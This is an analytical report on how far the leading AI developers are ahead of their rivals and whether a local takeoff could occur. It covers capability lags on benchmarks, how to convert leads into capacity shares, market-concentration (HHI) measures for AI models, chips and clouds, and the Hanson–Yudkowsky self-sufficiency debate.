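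A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Comparisons made on release day therefore measure the lag at its shortest, and an average over several months is usually longer.

The method also measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, while a capability lead is defined by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. The leader had 337 points 93 days ago, but Moonshot could take more or less time than that to reach 368. The two times are equal if both developers improve at the same steady pace, but they can differ greatly after a sudden jump. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. But it warned that this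 result doesn't predict whether they will match the jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index, which put the gap at zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days for that date. Dborin had already doubted the forecast, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

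### Open-weight models

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the skill. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its overall measure of capability. In hacking, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap was also about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

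AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* suggests that the gap is wider on long tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. This fits the fact that small differences in reliability compound at every step of a long task. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The four-month gap on short tasks is narrower than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

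Public tests probably make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the answers can leak into its training data. Part of the difference may also arise because the private tests cover skills at which open models are weaker.

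### The leading closed laboratories

The gaps between the leading closed laboratories matter more for judging whether one company is ahead of all the others, because an open-weight model's lag behind its closed rivals doesn't show this. The table applies Raschka's method to dated ECI scores, with one open-weight model for comparison.

| Follower's model | Score and release date | Earlier rival at that level | Lag |
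|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9, 24 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 109 days |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 155.1, 8 April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), 5 February 2026 | 62 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2, 16 April 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), 19 February 2026 | 56 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6, 20 April 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), 18 November 2025 | 153 days |

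Leads at the top were even shorter. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead for 23 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14 days before GPT-5.4 Pro did. These are leads in the forward sense, meaning the time a rival took to catch up.

The scores are too uncertain to measure a lag to the day. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Opus 4.7 runs from 153.1 to 164.1. At the bottom of that range, the model would have been almost five months behind Google, and at the top it would have led everyone. The models take many of the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated and the uncertainty about the gap is smaller than this range suggests. Even so, a two-month lag on the ECI is hard to distinguish from no lag.

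Models that tie on an index can also differ greatly in how well they do useful work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. But in November 2026, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. We can't convert this gap into months without knowing when earlier models scored 65%, and one organisation's tasks may suit one model better than another.

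Problems that two laboratories solved separately provide another kind of evidence. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic also published one, and has said that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, before OpenAI's proof was public. The two companies therefore had unreleased systems capable of the result within weeks of each other, which suggests that the gap between the leading companies is short, at least in mathematics. But the dates show only when each company succeeded, and one of them might have been able to solve the problem months earlier if it had tried.

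### Leads that outsiders can't see

Benchmark tables usually date a model from its public release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. Raschka counts Ergo's 177-day lag from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, in April, but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least 323, Ergo was about eight months behind Anthropic rather than six. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the listed scores earlier with private models.

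The true gap between two developers is the gap between their public releases, plus the time the leader holds back its model, minus the time the follower holds back its own. Suppose the follower releases a matching model two months after the leader. If the leader held its model back for three months and the follower for one, the true gap is four months. If both waited equally long, the true gap is also two months. If the leader waited one month and the follower three, there is no gap. A withheld model is therefore weak evidence of a large lead. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed.

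Outsiders occasionally see measurements of unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and published a chart that includes internal models. dprkay (2026) writes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from those models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one underlying model, so the chart doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic's next generation was. OpenAI has also published a measurement of an internal model that predicts text better than any it has released.

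Companies have a reason to hide evidence of a lead, because the information that would best show it may also help rivals close it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

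### From months to shares

Converting a lead in time into a ratio of capacities requires one assumption about growth. Suppose each rival has capacity C today and grows at a continuous rate g, so that it will have C × e^(gt) after a time t. A leader that is L ahead already has what the rivals will have after a time L, which is C × e^(gL). The leader therefore has e^(gL) times the capacity of any one rival.

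If there are N equal rivals, the leader's share of the total is e^(gL) / (e^(gL) + N), where g is the growth rate and L is the lead. The leader outweighs all of them together once e^(gL) is greater than N, so its lead must exceed ln(N) / g, or log₂(N) doubling times. For four rivals, that is two doubling times, however long a doubling takes.

The next table applies these formulas to a three-month lead over four equal rivals. The first row uses a rate that Davidson gave in 2023 for growth in the efficiency of AI software. The second and third use METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Results from more recent models suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a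 year, as *METR Time Horizons* explains. The last row uses a hypothetical rate far faster than either trend.

| Growth | Ratio to each rival | Leader's share | Lead needed to outweigh all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.2 | 23% | 24 months |
| Doubles every seven months | 1.3 | 25% | 14 months |
| Grows tenfold a year | 1.8 | 31% | 7.2 months |
| Doubles every month | 8 | 67% | 2 months |

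An actor with no lead would have a 20% share. At tenfold annual growth, a two-month lead like the one the ECI shows between closed laboratories would raise that to only 27%, and a further two months of hidden lead would raise it to 35%. Each doubling of the number of rivals adds only one doubling time to the lead needed to outweigh them combined. Outweighing ten equal rivals would take a lead of 12 months at tenfold annual growth, or 3.3 months with monthly doubling.

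Real rivals aren't equally far behind, and the closest one matters most. The average lag becomes less informative as growth gets faster. Suppose four rivals trail by one, two, three and six months, which still averages three months. At tenfold annual growth the leader's share is 30%, almost the same as if all four trailed by three months. With monthly doubling it is 53% instead of 67%, because the nearest rival alone has half of the leader's capacity.

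### When the growth rate changes

The formula assumes that g is constant. If it isn't, the ratio equals the leader's own growth over the last L months. Suppose a leader is three months ahead at tenfold annual growth, and any developer that reaches a certain capability starts doubling every month. The leader reaches it first and grows eightfold over the next three months, while its rivals grow by a factor of 1.8. The ratio rises from 1.8 to 8 and the leader's share from 31% to 67%, even though its lead is still three months.

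But a speed-up can also shrink a lead. If better chips reached every developer on the same day and all of them began doubling monthly, the ratio would stay at 1.8, but the rivals would need only 25 days to reach the leader's current level. So a shorter lead in months doesn't necessarily mean the leader has lost any of its advantage.

Recent data suggest that the growth rate does change, though more in some measures than in others. The clearest break is in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers score these predictions by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, the negative logarithm is 0.69,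 and if it gave 60%, the negative logarithm is 0.51.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of its models on code that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. A loss 0.05 higher than OpenAI's would put a follower more than two years behind at the old pace but less than four months behind at the new one.

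It is less clear that this reflects a lasting change in how fast capability grows. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, which would make the steep stretch partly a one-off catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of test data.

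The loss also omits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is about the same as the gap on the ECI between GPT-5.5 and models well over a year older, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability.

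The loss has broken from its trend, but the overall capability indices haven't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts text better may not gain as much from a long chain of reasoning. If so, a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls can't simply replace g in the formula.

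Capability indices have sped up at other times, however. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. It found no acceleration on a coding benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Such differences have a large effect on the conversion, because doubling g squares the ratio. If annual growth rose from tenfold to a hundredfold, a three-month lead would correspond to a ratio of 3.2 instead of 1.8, and the leader's share against four rivals would rise from 31% to 44%.

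### When developers grow at different rates

A lead stays the same number of months only if every developer follows the same path, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that they don't. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may really have sped up more than its rivals, but METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

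An advantage in growth rate eventually matters more than a head start, and measuring the lead on a single day would not reveal it. If a leader grows tenfold a year and its four rivals each grow fivefold, the ratio of the leader's size to each rival's doubles every year. A leader that starts 1.8 times as large as each rival would outweigh all four combined in about 14 months.

Such advantages may not last that long. The commentator nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, but at different times. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and took the lead. Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and passed OpenAI. On this reading, Anthropic adopted a productive method about a year late, and an observer who had extrapolated OpenAI's faster growth would have wrongly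 predicted that its lead would widen.

A similar test is possible for open-weight models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the open models' lag would shrink by almost five months a year. But in Dborin's average across 18 benchmarks, the lag stayed flat. Either the two doubling times are closer than estimated, or open models are catching up in the length of tasks they can complete but not on benchmarks in general.

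Converting a lag in months to a ratio in task length is also ambiguous when open and closed models improve at different rates. Mozilla puts the open models' lag at 4.4 months and says that this implies a ratio of 1.74. Closed models' task length grew by that factor over 4.4 months, so the ratio is correct if closed models were at the open models' current level 4.4 months ago. If the lag instead means that open models will need 4.4 months to reach the closed models' current level, the ratio is the open models' growth over that time, which is 2.2.

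Copying tends to keep leads short. A follower can read published research, hire the leader's staff, or train its model on the leader's outputs. If each of the leader's advances reaches its rivals after four months, the lead can't stay longer than four months, however fast the leader moves. Open-weight releases limit the lead further by giving everyone the same model at once. Any company with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the leader's advantage in model quality over such a company is at most its advantage over Kimi. That limit would disappear if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, as Alibaba did with its newest flagship. Even a short lead could also mean a large gap in capability if progress were fast enough. If capability doubled every month, a leader four months ahead would be 16 times as capable as its rivals.

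### What the ratio measures

A ratio of 1.8 applies only to the quantity whose growth rate went into the formula. If that quantity is the time horizon, the leader's models can complete tasks 1.8 times as long. They don't necessarily do 1.8 times as much useful work, because the value of the difference depends on the task. Points on the ECI are even harder to convert because the scale has no natural zero. For example, a model with 160 points isn't 7% more capable than one with 150.

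Combining the ratio with shares of compute can also count the same advantage twice. Davidson calculates the growth in effective compute for the largest training runs by adding the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending. A developer's share of compute already reflects its larger spending, so only its software lead should multiply that share. OpenAI had about 28% of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. If its software had been three months ahead and software efficiency doubled every year, its share of their effective compute would have been 32%. Tenfold annual growth would give 41%, but much of that growth probably comes from larger budgets and more chips.

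A follower may also do the work more cheaply by the time it catches up. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that came out five months later and performed about as well on the short tasks, cost $0.28, so the budget for one Opus run would have paid for more than 40 DeepSeek runs. Those prices include profit, and the leader's own costs had probably fallen in the meantime.

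## What do market-concentration indices say about frontier AI?

Being ahead of the nearest rival isn't enough to make a takeoff local, because the leader must outweigh all the others together. Economists have several standard ways to summarise the shares of every firm in a market. The simplest is the top firm's share, and another is the combined share of the largest few, often the largest four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes every firm into account by adding up the squares of their shares:

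HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one firm's share in per cent, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the first firm has half the market but contributes about two-thirds of the score. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same score. In this example, it is about 2.6.

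The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use the index to decide which mergers to examine closely. Under their 2023 guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is roughly the score of five or six equal firms. In the 2010 guidelines, the threshold was 2,500, the score of four equal firms. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, so a merger between a 10% firm and a 6% firm adds 120 points. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above 1,800 and adds more than 100 points. A company that outgrew all others by improving its own AI, as in Hanson's definition, would not trigger this test, because it would not have merged with another firm.

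### Models, clouds and countries

Akimitsu calculates the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. Model usage, measured by providers' shares of OpenRouter's traffic on 20 July 2026, scores 1,149, the same as a market of about nine equal providers. Cloud computing scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal companies, and the three largest have 63% of the market. Frontier developers score about 490, equivalent to roughly twenty equal developers, if each one's share is its fraction of the frontier models released in 2025. All three scores are well below 1,800, but some of the markets that supply the chip industry score above 8,000.

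The score of 490 comes from counting models, so a minor model counts as much as a leading one. A developer that released ten small models in a year would have ten times the share of a developer that released one model far better than anything else. A laboratory that kept its best system for internal use would have no share. For the cloud score, Akimitsu uses cloud revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity, but much of that revenue has nothing to do with AI.

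When Akimitsu groups frontier models by their developers' country, the score is 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. Grouping raises the score for the same reason a merger does. But the 2026 figure covers only 23 models, because the count stops in July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give 5,539, and moving three models from the first country to the second would lower it to 4,745. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations released 68, which gives a score of about 4,100. Many of the Chinese models came from companies that compete with one another, so the country score would help measure concentration in one actor mainly if a government took control of its country's developers.

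Akimitsu's method makes these scores lower bounds. Data sources often name only the larger firms and group the rest as "other". Akimitsu includes the others in the market total but adds no squares for them, as if they were countless tiny firms. Suppose three named firms have 30%, 20% and 10% of a market and unnamed firms have the remaining 40%. The named firms contribute 900 + 400 + 100 = 1,400 points. The unnamed firms would add only 40 points if they had 1% each, but four firms with 10% each would add 400, making the true score 1,800. Unnamed firms can add at most their combined share multiplied by the largest share any one of them could have, which here is 40 × 10 = 400.

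Such a lower bound applies only to the market the data cover. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, so the worldwide score for model usage could be higher or lower than 1,149.

### Different data, different scores

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a much higher score for language-model services, 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier, when OpenAI had 65% of the market. OpenAI's share then fell to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The four largest companies' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. The paper describes the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, which is correct under the 2010 threshold, but the market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 one.

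The two estimates are only a few months apart, so the gap between 2,086 and 1,149 probably reflects different data rather than a sudden change in the market. OpenAI's 34% share alone contributes 1,156 points, slightly more than Akimitsu's whole score for model usage.

Estimates of business use have the same problem. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that two widely quoted sources sample different businesses and measure different things. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reports shares of usage among companies in venture portfolios, while the corporate-card company Ramp estimates shares of paid subscriptions from card spending. An index that combined the two would have no clear meaning.

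The score also depends on how narrowly an analyst defines the market. *The Inference Bottleneck* cites reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had 54% of the market for AI programming tools in early 2026. That share alone contributes 2,916 points, well above either threshold. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives separate scores for different uses of models on OpenRouter in 2025. A few commercial providers dominated several of these uses, including programming, translation, and legal and health-related tasks. Programming is especially relevant to locality because it is part of the work of improving AI, but a company could sell most programming tools without doing most AI research.

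### An index for AI chips

Estimates of chip ownership are detailed enough to calculate an HHI. The calculation in the table uses rounded figures from Epoch AI for the end of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million H100e.

| Owner | H100e | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
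| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| Five together | 14.3 million | 71.5% | 1,245 |

The remaining 28.5% belongs to Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and many other owners. If none of them has more than Oracle, they add at most 28.5 × 5, or about 140 points. The score for chip ownership is therefore between about 1,245 and 1,390, roughly the score that seven or eight equal owners would produce. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, and outside investors may partly own some of the chips it credits to a single technology company, so the legal shares could differ.

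The score is lower for compute use than for ownership because the big owners rent out chips to many customers. The five leading developers were using about 38% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and the squares of their shares add up to about 325. If nobody else used more than SpaceXAI's 3.8%, all the other users together would add at most about 240 points, for a total of at most about 560. Google's and Meta's systems for ranking posts and advertisements may use more than 3.8%, but including them would raise the score only slightly.

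The result is very different if only the five developers are counted. OpenAI then has 28% of the compute, DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta's laboratory 16% and SpaceXAI 10%, and the score is about 2,220. This is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, but any index that covers only five laboratories will exceed that threshold, because even five equal firms score 2,000. The list could also change, since Epoch AI (2026) has started with American developers and plans to add Chinese ones that compete at the frontier.

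The index can also change little when a different company takes a wide lead. If DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of its 90% interval, and the others were at their medians, DeepMind would lead with 36% of the group's compute to OpenAI's 25%. The score would rise by only a tenth, to about 2,450.

### Why a high score isn't a local takeoff

The HHI can be nearly the same for a market with one dominant firm and a market with none. Suppose one firm has 50% of a market and fifty others have 1% each. The HHI is 2,500 + 50 = 2,550. A market of four firms with 25% each has an HHI of 2,500. Both markets have an effective number of about four firms, but the largest firm in the first is as big as all the others combined, while each firm in the second is only a third as big as the others combined.

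The HHI limits how large or small the top firm's share can be. The share can't exceed the square root of the HHI, because its square is part of the HHI. It also can't be less than the HHI divided by 100, because no other firm has a larger share. A score of 2,500 allows a top share anywhere from 25% to 50%. No firm can have half of the market if the HHI is below 2,500, and one firm must have more than half if it is above 5,000. Between those scores, the HHI alone isn't enough to tell whether any firm has half.

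The table applies these limits to the scores so far. Where a score is a lower bound, the upper limit on the top share could be somewhat higher than the table shows.

| Market | HHI | Effective number | Top share the HHI allows | Estimated top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models by developer, 2025 | 490 | 20 | 5–22% | |
| OpenRouter traffic by provider, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 | 11–34% | 19% |
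| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | 1,245–1,390 | 7–8 | 12–37% | 25% |
| Cloud revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 | 14–38% | at least 21% |
| Language-model services, early 2026 | 2,086 | 5 | 21–46% | 34% |
| Compute used by five developers, end of 2025 | 2,220 | 4.5 | 22–47% | 28% |
| Frontier models by country, to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 | 55–74% | about 70% |

No company has half of any market in the table, and the only majority belongs to a country. The top share shows this more directly than the index does, so the index is mainly useful for measuring locality when a source publishes an index score without the underlying shares.

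Changes in the index can be even more misleading than its level. A market with three firms at 30% each and one at 10% scores 2,800. If one of the large firms grows to 45% and 55 firms with 1% each split the rest, the score falls to 2,080. The leader has increased its share by half, but someone who followed only the index would think power was spreading. The index can also rise when the leader gains nothing, for example if its smaller rivals merge.

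A combined share also doesn't show how much the leader holds. OpenAI and Anthropic might each have 42% of the world's AI compute at the end of Epoch AI's five-year scenario. Together they would then contribute 2 × 42² = 3,528 points, nearly double the 2023 threshold, although neither would have a majority.

All of these measures also leave out the size of the market. Customers spent $3 billion on generative AI in 2023, according to an estimate quoted in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). OpenAI had most of that market, which was only about 0.003% of the world economy. Korinek and Vipra argue that the same degree of concentration would matter far more if AI could do any mental work that people can. The market for models would then be the entire economy, and control of it would bring political as well as economic power.

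### Firms that aren't independent

The standard index treats each firm as a separate actor, but AI companies invest in one another and sell one another chips, cloud services and models. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and *The Inference Bottleneck* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and has built one of its Copilot products on Anthropic's technology.

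Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map such ties systematically in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 model developers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations and distinguishes supply, investment, ownership and partnership, so an analyst can look for companies that might act together. But public documents leave out private deals, and the map is most complete around the developers the search started with.

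An analyst who wanted to count linked companies as one actor could add twice the product of their percentage shares to the index for each pair. Among the five developers, treating DeepMind and Anthropic as one actor with 45% of the group's compute would raise the index from 2,220 to roughly 3,220. This would poorly describe how they behave now, because they compete for customers and Google's stake doesn't let it direct Anthropic's research. But the increase shows how much the index depends on a judgement about who would cooperate with whom.

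### Concentration and market power

Economists also doubt that the index measures market power, a firm's ability to keep its prices well above its costs, which is what competition authorities care about most. Akimitsu summarises two warnings from 2019. Carl Shapiro argued that concentration alone isn't a reliable measure of market power, since a market may become concentrated because its best firms are winning customers. Steven Berry and co-authors warned against inferring market power directly from concentration, a method economists had already discredited, and called for studies of individual industries instead.

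Concentration can appear to rise or fall depending on where the market's boundaries are drawn. Akimitsu cites research showing that US product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. A national chain can cause both changes by opening a shop in a town that has only one, because the chain gains national share and the town gains a second seller.

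Language models are an example of high concentration with little power over prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the market's score at 2,650 in the third quarter of 2024, above even the 2010 threshold. Yet Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024 that many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs, which rise with each additional request. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which even two firms with nearly identical products can undercut one another until the price falls to cost.

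Even a good measure of market power would be an incomplete measure of locality. A company might charge low prices because it has close rivals, or because it wants customers' money and data for a research programme that is advancing faster than its rivals' programmes.

### Will a few developers win?

Korinek and Vipra think the economics of AI could still push the market towards a few developers. Training a leading model is a large fixed cost, which a developer with more customers can spread over more sales (economies of scale). The same model can also write software, answer customers' questions and summarise documents, so a developer that has paid for it once can enter many markets cheaply (economies of scope). Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, with an early advantage growing until one company has almost everything. They also worry about vertical integration, where one company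 controls several stages of production.

Prices offer some support for the argument about fixed costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that a model that costs 10% more to train typically sells for only about 4% more, as we would expect if developers spread their training costs over more users.

Fixed costs limit how many developers can break even. Suppose developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. At most five can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles and the market doesn't grow, only two can. If both double, five still can, so rising training costs reduce that number only if they grow faster than the market. Investors can keep more developers going at a loss for years, and a parent company such as Google can fund its laboratory from other income.

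Korinek and Vipra's paper shows how quickly a dominant position can weaken. When they circulated the first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market and its GPT-4 had a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without seeing which model wrote each. One of the labs near the top, xAI, had been founded only in March 2023.

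Sixteen laboratories had passed the 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI had kept improving its models and was still first, but its lead had become very small. A lead of D points on the leaderboard means that people will prefer the higher model's answer with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55% chance of being preferred, and it had a 58% chance against the best model from Anthropic, the fourth-ranked laboratory. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, so an index based on sales would have made it look more dominant than a comparison of the models did.

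This episode is good evidence that a lead in models didn't last in 2023 and 2024, when several laboratories could afford to catch up and some gave their models away. It is weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research, because a leader could then use its better model to improve the next one. The economies of scale in Korinek and Vipra's argument would also be stronger if each new model cost many times as much as the last.

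### Industries that use AI

AI could make other industries more concentrated even if many developers supply it. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) measured the share of job advertisements in each US industry that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where this share grew faster also became more concentrated. An increase in the share that was one standard deviation larger was associated with about 30% more growth in the HHI. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was less than 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Markups, which measure how far prices exceed costs, grew faster in the industries with more AI hiring in both periods. After 2019, therefore, market power grew faster in these industries even though concentration did not detectably do so, as Shapiro's warning suggests can happen.

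Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms can justify the cost first, and cheaper AI then helps them take customers from small firms. As AI spreads, smaller firms adopt it too and win some customers back. Concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI, then falls. About 18% of US businesses were using AI around the start of 2026, so the model predicts that further adoption will reduce concentration. That prediction has a narrow margin, because in the version they fitted to US data, only 15.2% of firms use AI, almost exactly the turning point.

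The result doesn't apply to the companies that develop AI. In the model, a very large number of AI producers have identical costs and charge the same price, and new ones enter until profits only cover the cost of entry. No developer can pull ahead, because the model leaves out the possibility of one using its own AI to build a better one.

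## How far does the leading actor depend on others' inputs?

Two companies with equal shares of the world's AI compute can have very different chances of pulling ahead. Suppose company A produces 80% of the improvements it uses, while company B produces 10% and gets the rest from suppliers, published research and rivals. If each makes its own research 50% more productive, A's progress speeds up by 40% and B's by only 5%. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave the extreme case of a firm that creates 1% of the progress it uses, where the same 50% improvement speeds up progress by only 0.5%. B is also easier to stop, because any supplier it can't replace could refuse to sell.

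### The 2008 argument over self-sufficiency

Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?" described progress as a loop in which one kind of tool helps people improve another, which then helps them improve the first. If the loop is short and the links are strong, a set of tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson thought such bursts usually ran out soon, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate. UberTool would need a whole loop within the company. He doubted that a small team could have one, because most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

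The list in "Friendliness Factors" includes cross-ownership as well as firms' need for one another's inputs. Firms with large stakes in each other mind less if a partner wins, and they share more information.

"Dreams of Autarky" consists of excerpts from an essay Hanson wrote in 1999. Hanson thought futurists habitually expected too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagined space colonies that needed almost nothing from Earth, although self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier and hardly anyone wanted to build those. In his view, a local takeoff would require similarly unrealistic self-sufficiency. Progress in one field would have to depend only on advances in that field, a small group would have to be able to keep producing them, and the field would have to be powerful enough to let the group take over the world. Isolated groups do become more capable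 over time, he wrote, but groups that trade also improve and remain far ahead.

Yudkowsky accepted much of this in "Total Nano Domination", posted the same day. However good Engelbart's software became, he would still have needed Intel's chips and a utility's electricity, neither of which he could have improved. Yudkowsky guessed that someone given a modern computer in 1950 couldn't use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. A nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds things from atoms, might be enough, because it could also build more nanofactories.

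Real machines might fall anywhere between these cases. One could make 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop gradually in many countries without any gaining a sudden advantage. He worried more about what would happen once competitors had brought their supply chains in-house. If a laboratory announced a 50% better battery today, little would change until somebody built a factory, but if a country could rebuild its weapons around the battery within minutes, the announcement could start a military crisis.

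In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that an AI would also need few ideas from outside. A programmer in 2008 could buy data for a new AI system but not ready-made knowledge, so each system had to learn for itself. He also rejected the scenario he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialised AIs trade skills and improve together. He thought an AI that could do biology research as well as a person would need abilities that let it learn many other jobs too, just as an economy that can make toasters can make light bulbs.

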